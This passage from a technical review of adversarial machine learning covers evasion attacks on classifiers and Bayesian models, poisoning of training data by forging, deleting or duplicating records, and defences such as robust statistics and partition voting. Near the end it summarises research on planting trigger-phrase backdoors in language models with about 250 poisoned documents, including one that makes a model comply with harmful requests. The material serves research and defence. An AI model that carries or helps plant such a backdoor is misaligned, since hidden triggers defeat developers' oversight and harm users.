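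When that last attack was run on a separately trained copy of the network, the original classified 95.7% of the resulting images correctly. The gap between attacking the network itself and attacking a copy was much wider on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Seven steps of PGD reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 50%, while the same attack computed on a copy with ordinary training left it at 86%. A tester who attacks a copy instead of the defended network can therefore greatly overstate a defence's accuracy. FlowPure is a more extreme case, since it failed almost completely once attackers also knew the purifier.

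### Digits, spam and malware, 2020 to 2021

The first tests of ARA on neural networks predate much of this advice. In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach*, Gallego and colleagues trained a small network with 50 hidden units on 50,000 MNIST digits and tested it on 10,000 others. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and their own training-time defence under FGSM and PGD attacks of increasing strength.

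They present the results as curves of accuracy against attack strength, without a table. The ARA network stays more accurate than the other two under both attacks as the strength grows. Gallego Alcalá repeats the comparison in his thesis and finds that ARA's advantage increases with attack strength. In the thesis, the undefended network's accuracy falls to about 50% under the strongest FGSM attack.

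This supports the claim that the defence helps, but is weaker evidence about an informed attacker. Neither work gives the number of PGD steps in the tests or the kind of attack used for adversarial training. Neither makes clear whether the attacker followed the gradient of the averaged prediction or that of a single sampled network. If the attacker used a single network, some of the measured robustness would come from the mismatch between that network and the averaged prediction.

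Gallego Alcalá also tested the training-time defence on spam, where the attacker inserts words. The hardened logistic regression scored 94.6% on attacked mail and the hardened neural network scored 96.0%, higher than the 93.1% and 93.7% they scored on unaltered mail without hardening. He suggests that the simulated attacks act as a regulariser. Another possibility is that the spammer chooses words in a predictable pattern, which the hardened models learn to recognise. He doesn't report whether the spammer chose his words again after the hardening, which might have removed the pattern.

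The malware test in the 2020 preprint comes closer to simulating an attacker who knows the model. The classifier was a multinomial regression, which extends logistic regression to several labels. It sorted program files into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless files, using 76 yes-or-no features such as the presence of certain operation codes. Half of the files were malware. Accuracy fell from 69% on unaltered files to 53% when the attacker could change one feature, and to 42% when the attacker could change four.

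Gallego and colleagues then applied their operation-time defence against attackers who could change one feature. The defender simulated original files and kept those whose simulated attack differed from the observed file in at most one of the 12 most informative features. This defence raised accuracy from 52% to 66%, recovering nearly all of the accuracy lost to the attack. Averaging with equal weights over all files that differ in one feature also gave 52%, so the gain came from modelling the attacker. The defence also needed fairly little computation, since even with a wider tolerance of two features, five simulated originals were enough to beat the undefended classifier.

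Gallego and colleagues call this attacker a worst case because he knows the classifier's true probabilities, but he does not know the defence. To estimate how the defender will label an altered file, he averages the classifier's probabilities over 40 random files that differ from it in one feature, which is roughly the equal-weight defence. The defender centres her beliefs about his utilities and probabilities on their true values. The test therefore gives her a more accurate model of the attacker than he has of her.

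A fully adaptive test would be easy here because, with one change allowed, each file has only 77 versions, including the original. A tester could run the complete defence on every version, several times each since the defence is random, and submit the one that most often passes as harmless. This test doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients can't affect it.

### The 2025 tests on MNIST

Arce and colleagues give the most detailed figures for neural networks. They used Bayesian neural networks throughout and limited the attacker to changes of length 2. The one-step and 50-step attacks try to cause wrong labels. The last column gives the average loss, −log p(y|x'), under the 50-step attack.

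| Defence | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, 50 steps | Loss, unaltered | Loss, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training (one step) | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| One step plus noise | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixture of attacks | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Attack network | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 4.64 |
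| Operation-time, online | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 3.46 | 4.10 |
| Operation-time, offline | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 10.18 | 10.71 |

All four training-time defences in the table also trained on images that were unaltered or, in the mixture, had only random noise.

Under the 50-step attack, adversarial training with a one-step attack scored 14%, and training with the same attack plus noise scored 67%. Arce and colleagues conclude that the probabilistic formulation lets the network learn more from the attacks. This comparison is limited evidence for that, because their version of adversarial training is weak. It used one-step attacks, whereas Madry and colleagues trained on many-step attacks.

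*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes how one-step adversarial training can reach a "degenerate" solution, in which the network makes one-step attacks ineffective instead of becoming robust. It also reports that randomly dropping parts of the input during training limits this effect, probably because the simulated attacks become more varied. Adding noise to a one-step attack may help for the same reason, whether or not the noise represents uncertainty about an attacker.

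Even so, the degenerate solution doesn't fully explain the baseline's failure. A network that had only learned to weaken one-step attacks should do well against them, but this one classified only 44% correctly under a one-step attack. Its accuracy on unaltered digits also fell by nine percentage points, although half of its training images were unaltered. In a regression task on Californian housing data, the typical error under the 50-step attack was 1.69 with adversarial training and 0.43 with no defence. Something other than the lack of uncertainty seems to have hurt this baseline's performance.

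Two more networks would help to settle the matter, one trained on many-step attacks without noise and the other on images with noise alone. The second matters because noise can itself make a network more robust to small changes, as in randomised smoothing. The mixture includes noise-only images, but Arce and colleagues report no results for a network trained only on these.

The mixture also did worse than no defence on the housing data, with an error of 0.52 under the 50-step attack. The attack network did slightly better than no defence, at 0.41, but its error on unaltered data was 0.33 instead of 0.20. So a varied set of simulated attacks does not help on every task.

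These tests also cover only a narrow range of attacks. The attacks in the mixture all take one step, and all the attacks in the evaluation have the same limit on length. Schott and colleagues' finding concerned attackers with a different kind of limit, and the 2025 tests do not show whether training on a mixture would help against them.

### Attacks on the operation-time defences

The online operation-time defence has the highest accuracy under the 50-step attack, at 81%. Arce and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box, but they don't state whether the gradients passed through the averaging over training images or only through the underlying networks, so it is unclear whether the defence would be as accurate against an informed attacker.

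The figures give reason to doubt the online defence's result. Increasing the attack from one step to 50 lowers accuracy by 26 percentage points for the undefended network and 16 for the mixture, but by only two for the online defence. If the attacker computed his gradients on the undefended networks, the result resembles a CIFAR-10 test by Madry and colleagues. They attacked their defended network with examples computed on an ordinary copy of it and found an accuracy of 86% instead of 50%.

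Even if the gradients passed through the defence, they may have been of little use. In the earlier example, the attacked versions of two training images were at distances of 5 and 6 from x', and nearly all the weight fell on the nearer one when σ was 0.5. If the nearer image has the right label and the other a wrong one, a small change to x' has almost no effect on the output, so the gradient is nearly zero, as in the rounding example.

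An attacker who knows how the defence works needs no gradient here. He can move x' in the direction from the right image's attacked version to the wrong one's. If the two versions are 8 apart, the two images have equal weight after a move of 0.69. After a move of 1, which is half of his allowance, the wrong image has about 22,000 times the weight of the right one. Other training images may also be close to x', so the real defence could be harder to fool than this. A test of the defence should still include an attack of this kind, which would be simple to run.

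The defence may also be random. Arce and colleagues average over a random subsample of the training images to save memory. If the defender draws a new subsample for each input, the attacker has to find a change that works against most subsamples, which he can do by running the attack against many of them at once.

The losses are another reason not to rely too heavily on the accuracy figures. A network that gave every digit a probability of 10%, whatever the image, would have a loss of 2.30. Under the 50-step attack, every defence in the table has a higher loss than this, including the mixture. The online defence has a higher loss even on unaltered digits, although it labels 89% of them correctly. If its right answers add almost nothing to the loss, its wrong answers give the true digit a probability of about one in 46 trillion on average. These probabilities would badly mislead a defender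 who used them to weigh errors of unequal seriousness.

The results for wine, where the models predict a quality score from chemical measurements, raise a related problem. The online defence has a typical error of 1.11 both on unaltered data and under the 50-step attack. But the scores in this public collection have a standard deviation of only about 0.9. If Arce and colleagues kept the original scale, as the undefended network's error of 0.75 suggests, always predicting the average score would give a lower error than this defence. The attack may fail to increase the error because the defence's predictions barely use the measurements.

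### How often attacks occur

If we assume for the sake of argument that all the accuracies in the table are correct, the best defence depends on r, the share of inputs that are attacked. With the 50-step attack, the mixture's overall accuracy is 0.97 − 0.27r and the online defence's is 0.89 − 0.08r, so the mixture is better unless more than about 42% of inputs are attacked. The undefended network's accuracy is 0.96 − 0.90r, which is higher than the online defence's if r is below about 8.5%, but always lower than the mixture's.

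The defender has to make this judgement whatever the attacker knows, and worst-case accuracy alone doesn't help her make it. But r also depends on which network she chooses. If attackers can see that one network fails on 94% of altered digits and another on 30%, they have more reason to attack the first.

These results are hard to compare with other research on robustness because neither the 2020 nor the 2025 tests of ARA defences include CIFAR-10, the dataset researchers most often use to compare defences. A defence that does well on MNIST may not do well on photographs like those in CIFAR-10. On that dataset, with the usual small limit on the change to each pixel, Madry and colleagues' network kept 46% accuracy under a 20-step attack in 2017. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, also using adversarial training, reached about 74% against a standard set of strong attacks, with much larger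 networks and a great deal of artificial training data. Even the best defences remain far below the accuracy networks reach without an attack, which is close to 100%.

### Attacks on Bayesian neural networks

Some researchers have hoped that Bayesian neural networks would resist attacks without any special defence, and in 2020 Ginevra Carbone and colleagues gave an argument for this. Images of a given kind, such as handwritten digits, occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. Training data determine how a network behaves along that part but do little to constrain it in directions that lead out of it, where attackers find harmful changes. Different networks from the posterior are therefore likely to have gradients that point off the data in different directions. In the limit of very large networks and unlimited data, these gradients cancel in the average, so an attacker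 cannot use the averaged gradient to find harmful changes.

The argument applies to an idealised limit and to attacks that use gradients. A defender has a finite network, limited data and an approximate posterior, so the cancellation may not be complete. An attacker also does not need a large gradient, because norm-bounded PGD rescales each step.

In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues tested the claim and rejected it. Fairly simple attacks succeeded against networks trained with every method of approximating the posterior that they tried, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is very slow but usually the most accurate. Feng's group also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier work that had reported natural robustness. In Arce and colleagues' tests, the undefended network was also a Bayesian neural network, and the 50-step attack cut its accuracy from 96%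 to 6%.

A second hope was that a Bayesian model would at least show that it was unsure when someone had tampered with an input. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed attacks on both the prediction and the stated uncertainty. In one kind of attack, the attacker chooses a quantity g that he wants to control, such as the predicted value, and a target G* for its average. He then solves

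min_{x'} ‖μ(x') − G*‖², where μ(x') = E[g(x', y)],

over all x' within a set distance of the original. The average is over the model's predictive distribution, so it includes the uncertainty about the weights. The gradient is 2(μ(x') − G*) ∇μ(x'), a product of two averages. He estimates each from its own set of random draws, because using the same draws for both would bias the product.

In the other kind of attack, the attacker chooses a complete distribution π_A(y) for the model to report, such as one that is confident of a wrong value. He then looks for the x' that minimises KL(π_A(y) ‖ π(y|x', T)), the difference between his target and the model's predictive distribution. The gradient of this divergence contains a ratio of averages, which simple sampling estimates with bias, so Arce and colleagues correct the bias with randomly chosen extra samples. Both attacks need only draws from the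 posterior, not a formula for it.

One of their examples shows why the model's stated uncertainty may give no warning of an attack. The model predicts y from two inputs, with true weights of −1 and 2 and noise of variance 1, and learns from 700 examples. The attacker wants a prediction of 3. When both inputs are 0, the model predicts about 0, and the attacker needs to move the inputs a distance of 3/√5, or about 1.34. This shifts the prediction by three standard deviations of the noise.

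The variance the model reports, however, rises only from 1 to about 1.003. It depends on uncertainty about the weights, which is low after 700 examples. Typical inputs in this example have a length of about 1.4, so the altered one looks ordinary. The model's confidence about how y depends on the inputs it received is justified, but it cannot detect that these are not the real inputs.

A common measure of a classifier's uncertainty is the entropy of its prediction, −Σ_y p(y|x') log p(y|x'), which is 0 if the classifier is certain and 2.30 if it gives all ten digits equal probability. An attacker can raise the entropy of a genuine input so that the defender discards it, or lower the entropy of an input the classifier was never meant to handle. An attack that only raises the entropy of genuine inputs hardly affects accuracy. In the MNIST tests, the undefended network still labelled 89% of digits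 correctly under such an attack.

An attacker who manipulates the entropy of a model's predictions can do harm if the defender acts on that entropy. Arce and colleagues tested this by mixing MNIST digits with an equal number of images of clothing, which no digit label fits. The defender discarded the half of the images with the highest entropy and labelled the rest. The attacker altered the digits to cause wrong labels and raise their entropy, and altered the clothing to lower its entropy. A perfect filter would discard all the clothing, while one that chose at random would leave at most half of the labels correct.

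The network trained on the mixture and the one trained with the attack network did best at every strength of attack. Both operation-time defences were less accurate than these two on the images they kept, even when there was no attack, although they had looked better under strong attacks when compared on accuracy alone.

The attack here was probably not the strongest available either. For the digits, the attacker used PGD⁺, a method from Feng and colleagues that uses 25 steps to cause wrong labels and 25 to raise the entropy. PGD⁺ left the undefended network labelling 53% of digits correctly, compared with 6% after 50 steps of ordinary PGD. Ordinary PGD also left that network very confident in its wrong answers, so many of the mislabelled digits would pass an entropy filter. An attacker who knew about the filter would try both methods and use whichever left the defender with more wrong labels.

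## Altered training data and Bayesian defences

An attacker who poisons the training data can make the defender misjudge inputs that nobody has touched.

Suppose a defender has an archive of 100 labelled messages that contain the word "invoice", and 80 of them are spam. If she started with a uniform prior on the spam rate, her posterior is a Beta(81, 21) distribution, with a mean of 81/102, or 0.79. An attacker then adds 40 forged messages that contain the word and are labelled legitimate, and the mean falls to 81/142, or 0.57. If the word is her only evidence and she blocks messages above a spam probability of 60%, she blocked messages with the word before the attack and will now deliver them.

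She cannot detect the forgery from the posterior, because its standard deviation is 0.04 both before and after. The original estimate of 0.79 is more than five standard deviations from the new mean. More data of the same kind would make her more confident in the wrong rate.

### Steering a posterior with genuine records

An attacker can do similar damage without forging data. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025) developed attacks that only delete or repeat genuine records. They assume that the attacker knows the defender's model and data, and that the defender doesn't suspect an attack.

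He gives each record X_i a whole-number weight w_i. A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone and 2 duplicates it. The defender then arrives at the posterior

π_w(θ|X) ∝ π(θ) Π_i p(X_i|θ)^{w_i},

where θ stands for the model's parameters and π(θ) for her prior. The attacker also chooses a target π_A(θ), the beliefs that he would like her to hold, and solves

min_w KL(π_A ‖ π_w), subject to Σ_i |w_i − 1| ≤ B and w_i ≤ L.

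B is the number of changes the attacker is willing to risk, and L is the maximum number of copies of any one record. Because the target is a complete distribution, the attacker can try to shift one parameter and leave the others unchanged, which makes the attack harder to notice.

To see which records to change, he computes how the objective responds to each weight:

E_{π_w}[log p(X_i|θ)] − E_{π_A}[log p(X_i|θ)].

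If the value is negative, the record is more probable under the beliefs he wants her to have than under her current ones, so he should repeat it. He should delete records with a positive value. In the spam example, with the 0.57 posterior as his target, the value is −0.75 for a legitimate message and 0.33 for a spam message, so repeating a legitimate message moves her beliefs closer to his target than deleting a spam message does.

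If L is 2, the attacker can duplicate all 20 legitimate messages, and he then has to delete 27 spam messages to lower the mean to 0.57. That is 47 changes, compared with 40 forgeries. If the defender removes duplicates, the attacker has to delete 53 of the 80 spam messages.

The attacker needs only random draws from the two distributions, not formulas for them, so the attack works on any model that the defender can fit by sampling. The objective is convex if the weights may be fractions, but the problem is hard if they must be whole numbers. Carreau and colleagues tried two approximate methods. One finds the best fractional weights and rounds them, and the other changes one record at a time and recomputes the gradient after each change. They compared both with a version of FGSM that computes the gradient once and changes the B records with the largest gradient values.

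| Data | Records | Changes | What the attacker moved | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression | 100 | 30 | slope | about 0.3 | about 0 |
| Boston house prices | 404 | 30 | effect of the number of rooms | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Mexican microcredit trial | 16,560 | 20 | effect of credit on profits | −4.71 | 6.28 |

In the housing data, the attack deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few. The estimated effect of a house's age hardly changed, so an analyst checking the other coefficients would have found nothing odd.

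In the microcredit example, the attacker changed only 0.12% of the records. On the original data, the 95% interval for the effect of credit on profits included zero, so a policymaker had no reason to expand the programme. After the attack, the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, which suggested that credit raises profits.

Part of this fragility comes from the model. The standard deviation of the estimated effect fell from 6.02 to 3.22, and 20 changes among 16,560 records can only reduce it that much by removing very extreme profits. A model with normally distributed errors gives such records enormous influence. The simulations support this explanation. With ten changes among 100 records, the attacker could hardly move the slope when the data lay close to the line, but reduced it to about 0.05 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1.0.

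The attacker can also change how sure the defender is. In the simulated regression, 25 changes doubled the standard deviation of the slope, mostly by deleting the records farthest from the centre. Reducing the standard deviation was harder, and 35 or more changes lowered it by only about a quarter.

Carreau and colleagues also poisoned a spam filter trained on 979 text messages. The filter treated the word "your" as a sign of spam, with a 0.6% probability that its true effect went the other way. The FGSM version of the attack needed 25 changes to push that probability above 90%. The more careful methods never pushed it that high because they also tried to preserve every other coefficient, so the attack is easier for someone who does not care about side effects.

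### What a prior can do

An informative prior helps to some extent. On the housing data, after an attack designed for her model, a defender's estimate was 0.61 with a very broad prior, 0.67 with a prior centred on 3.0 with a variance of 0.1, and 1.38 when that variance was reduced to 0.01. The poisoner does not need to know which prior she uses, since attacks designed for a different prior moved the estimate nearly as far.

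Carreau and colleagues take this as evidence that informative priors are more robust. But the prior was centred on 3.0, close to the 3.1 to 3.2 that the clean data gave, so the experiment tested only a prior that was already about right. A tight prior centred on a wrong value would resist clean data as strongly as poisoned data.

A prior is safest when it comes from data that the poisoner could not reach. Suppose the spam defender also has a trusted archive of 100 older messages with "invoice", 80 of them spam. Her estimate after the forgery would be 161/242, or 0.67. The poisoner would have to forge about 80 messages instead of 40 to bring it down to 0.57.

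### Averaging over possible alterations

The ARA defence applies the averaging from earlier sections to the whole archive. Let T' be the training data that the defender holds, a an attack that may have produced them, and a⁻¹(T') the data as they were before that attack. Rios Insua and colleagues propose that she choose the answer ŷ for an input x that maximises

∫ ψ_D(ŷ | x, a⁻¹(T')) p(a|T') da,

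where ψ_D is her expected utility if she had learned from the unaltered data. In words, she undoes each possible attack, works out how good each answer would then be, and averages by how likely each attack is. If she gives equal weight to "40 forged" and "clean" in the spam example, her estimate is halfway between 0.79 and 0.57, or 0.68. She blocks the message again.

The weights come from Bayes' rule. With T = a⁻¹(T'),

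p(a|T') ∝ p(a|T) p(T).

The factor p(a|T) is the probability that a poisoner who found the data T would choose the attack a. The defender estimates it by simulating his decision. In the example, he wants her estimate to fall below 60%, which takes at least 34 forged messages, and he might forge 40 to leave a margin. Suppose she thinks the cost of one forgery, as a fraction of what success would earn him, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.05. Forging 40 messages is worthwhile for him if the fraction is below 0.025, so the probability of an attack is 0.5.

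The factor p(T) is the probability of the original, untampered data. A defender who considers every spam rate equally likely gives each possible count of spam in 100 messages a probability of 1/101, and each count in 140 messages 1/141. If she has no view on how many messages to expect, her weight on "forged" rises only from 50% to 58%, and her estimate becomes 0.70.

The archive gives her so little evidence about the forgery because she considers a 57% spam rate no less plausible than an 80% rate. Suppose she also checks a small trusted sample by hand, 20 messages from a source the poisoner cannot reach, and 16 are spam. An original archive with 80 spam messages in 100 is then about 11 times as probable as one with 80 in 140. The weight on "forged" rises to 92%, and her estimate of the spam rate, with the checked messages included, is 0.78.

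Without such a sample, her estimate of the original spam rate depends largely on her assumptions about the poisoner. If he may have forged any number of the 60 legitimate messages, the original rate could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.99. Treating every number as equally likely gives an estimate of 0.76.

### Why the calculation grows

The spam example is easy because only the number of forged messages matters, which leaves 61 cases. In a real filter, the messages contain different words, so it also matters which messages the poisoner altered. A filter trained on three quarters of Spambase learns from about 3,450 messages, and there are more than 10^81 ways to choose which 1% of them were altered. In an evasion attack with one added word, the defender had at most 55 possible originals to consider.

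She also has to simulate the poisoner for each candidate archive, and each simulation requires solving the kind of problem that Carreau and colleagues solved. Their one-record-at-a-time attack on the 404 houses took 82 seconds on a large server. At that speed, simulating 1,000 poisoners would take about 23 hours for each candidate.

One way out is to assume that the poisoner forged each record independently, with some probability e. If g(x, y) is the defender's distribution for what he would write, every record has probability

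(1 − e) p(x, y|β) + e g(x, y),

and the sum over all the ways to choose the forged records becomes a product with one factor per record. The cost then grows only in proportion to the size of the archive. The assumption is false for a poisoner who forges either 40 messages or none, but she can represent much of that by being uncertain about e.

Rios Insua and colleagues assume that the defender can reverse an attack once she knows which one it was. This holds for forged records, which she can throw out, but not for deleted messages, because the remaining messages do not determine what the deleted ones contained. She would have to average over the possible contents as well. Their attacker also sees the input x before he chooses how to poison the data. A real poisoner often acts months earlier and has to guess which inputs will come.

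They give the defence only in this general form and leave p(a|T') to be calculated for each application. Their worked example, ACRA, assumes clean training data, and the group's other tests also cover only evasion attacks. Theory and small examples therefore support the ARA poisoning defence, but its accuracy on real data has not been measured.

### Guarantees from the share of bad data

Robust statistics makes no assumptions about what the poisoner wants. In the contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, a fraction e of the data may be anything, and the rest are uncorrupted. An estimator is robust if no choice of the bad data can change its value much.

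In the spam example, 40 of the 140 messages may be bad, so e is about 0.29. If all 40 are forged legitimate messages, the honest rate is 80/100. If all 40 are forged spam, it is 40/100. With s for the observed share of spam, the honest rate can lie anywhere from

(s − e)/(1 − e) to s/(1 − e),

which here is 0.40 to 0.80. No estimator can narrow this range, because the same archive could have arisen in any of these ways. The defender's safest single estimate is the midpoint, 0.60, which is wrong by at most 0.20. The width of the range is e/(1 − e), so when half of the data may be bad and half of the messages are spam, the range runs from 0 to 1.

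For measurements, such as the length of a message, the defender can take the median. Suppose the honest values follow a normal distribution and the poisoner puts all his forgeries at one extreme. He moves the median by 0.14 standard deviations if 10% of the records are forged, 0.57 if 30% are, and 0.97 if 40% are. Once half are forged, he can move it any distance. He can do the same to the ordinary mean with a single record. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the records at each end and averages the rest, and it fails once the forged share exceeds the share cut from each end.

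Neither method suits yes-or-no labels directly, because the median of 80 spam and 60 legitimate labels is just "spam". The defender can instead estimate the spam rate in separate groups and take the median of the estimates. Suppose ten mail servers each hold ten honest messages containing "invoice", eight of them spam. A poisoner who can add messages to only four servers cannot move the median from 0.8, however many he adds. If he can add messages to all ten, four forgeries labelled legitimate in each server lower every group's estimate, and so the median, to 0.57. The method protects the defender as long as the poisoner reaches fewer than half of the groups.

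For regression, the TRIM defence repeatedly fits the model to only the records with the smallest errors. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports that TRIM and two other robust methods, Huber regression and SEVER, fail when the attacker keeps the poisoned records close to the honest ones. With enough poisoned records, the fit moves towards them, and some honest records then have larger errors than the poisoned ones. Several such defences also require the defender to specify in advance what share of records to reject, which she seldom knows.

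The same paper proposes BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian linear regression and rejects records that lie outside an interval around its mean prediction. The defender doesn't have to specify what share of the records is poisoned. The reported advantage is against poisoned records that are inconspicuous but numerous. But BayesClean still judges each record by how surprising it is, so it could not catch the 40 forged messages in the spam example, because each one looks like an ordinary legitimate message.

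### Coarsened and heavy-tailed posteriors

A Bayesian can also keep her model and trust the data less. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, note that an ordinary posterior concentrates as the data grow, even when the model is slightly wrong. They therefore condition on the event that the unaltered data lie within some distance of the observed data, rather than on the exact observed data. They measure the distance by relative entropy (KL divergence) and put a prior on how large it may be.

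The result is approximately the ordinary posterior with the likelihood raised to a fractional power. For the spam rate, this amounts to replacing the number of messages n with

α_n = 1/(1/n + 1/α), where α = 1/(2ε²)

and ε is roughly how far the defender thinks tampering could shift the rate. This choice of α suits rates near one half.

Miller and Dunson tested the method on simulated coin tosses, using a tolerance of 0.02, to judge whether the coin was fair. When corrupted data made a fair coin appear to land heads 51% of the time, the ordinary posterior probability of fairness became low once there were enough tosses, while the coarsened one stayed high. When the rate was 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability also became low.

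In the spam example, a tolerance of 0.2 gives α = 12.5, so the defender treats her 140 messages as if they were about 11.5. Her estimate is 0.56, almost the same as before, because the method discounts forged and honest messages equally. But her 95% interval widens from 0.49–0.65 to about 0.3–0.8. The wider interval shows her how uncertain the estimate is, which helps if she can ask a person to check uncertain messages, but not if she has to block or deliver them based on her best estimate.

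This caution also has a drawback when nobody tampers, because α_n never rises above 12.5 however many honest messages she collects. Miller and Dunson name this as the method's main disadvantage, and a larger tolerance makes it worse.

She can discount only the records that fit badly by replacing the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails. With normal errors, a record ten standard units from the prediction pulls on the estimate ten times as hard as a record one unit away. With a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it pulls only about 0.4 times as hard. This would probably have made the microcredit estimate much harder to manipulate, because a few extreme profits would have had less influence. Heavier tails give little protection against forged records that look ordinary.

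### Certified training on separate partitions

Some defences guarantee individual predictions. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed one in 2020 that splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and takes a vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part by its content, so adding a forged record or deleting a record can affect only one classifier. Replacing a record counts as a deletion and an addition, so it can affect two.

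Suppose that 1,000 classifiers vote on how to label a message. "Spam" gets 600 votes and the runner-up gets 100. In the worst case, each forged record moves one vote from "spam" to the runner-up. After 249 forgeries, "spam" still wins by 351 votes to 349, and the 250th produces a tie. The guarantee assumes nothing about the content of the forged records or the poisoner's goal.

The assumption that one forged message ruins a whole classifier is pessimistic, since this seldom happens. A drawback of the method is that each classifier learns from only a thousandth of the data, so on hard tasks the classifiers may be too weak for the vote to have a clear winner.

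| Defence | What it guarantees | Where the guarantee ends |
|---|---|---|
| Median of measurements | The estimate stays within a limited distance of the honest one | Half of the records are forged |
| Trimmed mean | The same | The forged share exceeds the share cut from an end |
| Median over groups | The estimate stays within the range of the honest groups | The poisoner reaches half of the groups |
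| Coarsened posterior | A small change in the data changes the posterior only a little | No fixed share; it follows the data once the shift exceeds the tolerance |
| Vote over partitions | The answer to a given input does not change | The number of altered records reaches half the margin of the vote |

### What knowledge of the aim is worth

A defender who knows the poisoner's aim can narrow the range that the contamination model allows. If he wants spam delivered, he has no reason to forge spam messages, so the honest rate must lie between 0.57 and 0.80. This reduces the largest possible error of the midpoint from 0.20 to 0.11.

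The table shows how wrong four estimates of the spam rate would be in three situations. All four use the same archive of 80 spam and 60 legitimate messages. The two ARA defenders give equal weight to a clean archive and to the attack they expect.

| Estimate | He forged 40 legitimate messages | Nobody forged anything | He forged 40 spam messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive taken at face value, 0.57 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.17 |
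| ARA, expecting forged legitimate mail, 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| ARA, expecting forged spam, 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| No assumption about the aim, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Guessing the attacker's aim correctly nearly halves the error compared with the estimate that assumes no aim. A wrong guess makes the error larger than doing nothing would, at 0.31 instead of 0.22 in one case and 0.28 instead of 0.17 in the other.

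Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody poisoned the archive. If she expects forged legitimate mail, her estimate will have a lower average squared error than the estimate of 0.60 only if the chance that a poisoner would forge in that direction is above about 79%.

But she can allow for several possibilities at once. If she thinks the chances are 50% for a clean archive, 40% for forged legitimate mail and 10% for forged spam, she can use ARA to average over all three, which gives an estimate of 0.64. If these probabilities are right, no other estimate has a lower average squared error. The danger is misplaced confidence, and a defender who cannot say in which direction a poisoner would shift the estimate gains nothing from modelling his aims.

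If the defender expects forged legitimate messages in her archive, she overestimates the spam rate by 0.11 even when nobody has forged anything. A rival who wants her to block honest mail can therefore benefit without altering any data, by convincing her that a spammer is poisoning the archive.

Modelling a poisoner's aims adds little when he uses extreme records, because trimming or a heavy-tailed model already removes most of their influence. It can help more when each forged record looks ordinary, because robust methods cannot tell such records from honest data, and the direction in which the forgeries shift the results is one of the few clues left. Miller and Dunson, whose own method does not model the corruption, say that it would be most sensible to include a model of the process if one could easily be built. Building one is far from easy for the poisoning of large data sets.

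### A fixed number of documents

The defences based on e measure the poisoner's strength by the share of the data he controls. This suits the spam-rate example, where he needs 40 forgeries for every 100 honest messages, and so 40,000 for every 100,000. Recent evidence suggests that the share of the data is the wrong measure for some attacks on language models.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. In this study, the trigger made a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of the beginning of a normal text, the trigger and a run of random tokens.

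Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it succeeded at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

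The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoor in this case made the model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The spam archive suggests one explanation. Suppose the poisoner picks a nonsense word that no honest message contains and forges 250 legitimate messages with it. The defender's estimated spam rate for that word is 1/252, or 0.4%, whether her archive holds a thousand messages or a billion, because only the forged messages contain the word. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution by clean text.

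A guarantee against changes to a fraction of the training data can therefore hold even when a backdoor attack succeeds. If a developer could guarantee that altering 1% of the training data would barely change a model's average error, the guarantee for the 13-billion-parameter model would cover 2.6 billion altered tokens, about 6,000 times as many as the poisoner used. But it would limit only the average error on ordinary text, where the trigger never occurs. The partition vote fits this threat better because its guarantee is stated as a number of altered records. However, to withstand 249 poisoned documents at the margin above, the developer would have to split the data among 1,000 models. At the same ratio of data to parameters, each would have 13 million parameters instead of 13 billion.

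Souly and colleagues studied simple behaviours, and they did not test whether backdoors planted at the start survive the safety training that developers apply before release. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Their largest model was also small compared with the 405-billion-parameter model Meta had released the year before. The claim that 250 documents would be enough at that scale is an extrapolation, although the trend across the sizes they tested gives no reason to expect a much larger number.

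They also observe that the poisoner has to act first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. A guess about the poisoner's aim could therefore be useful even if the defender cannot estimate the poisoner's share of the data. If the attack needs a trigger that honest users never type, the defender can search for rare strings that recur across documents and check what follows them. Gibberish would be easy to find this way, but a backdoor whose documents read like normal text would be harder. Souly and colleagues leave filtering training data to future work.

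## Repeated decisions against an opponent

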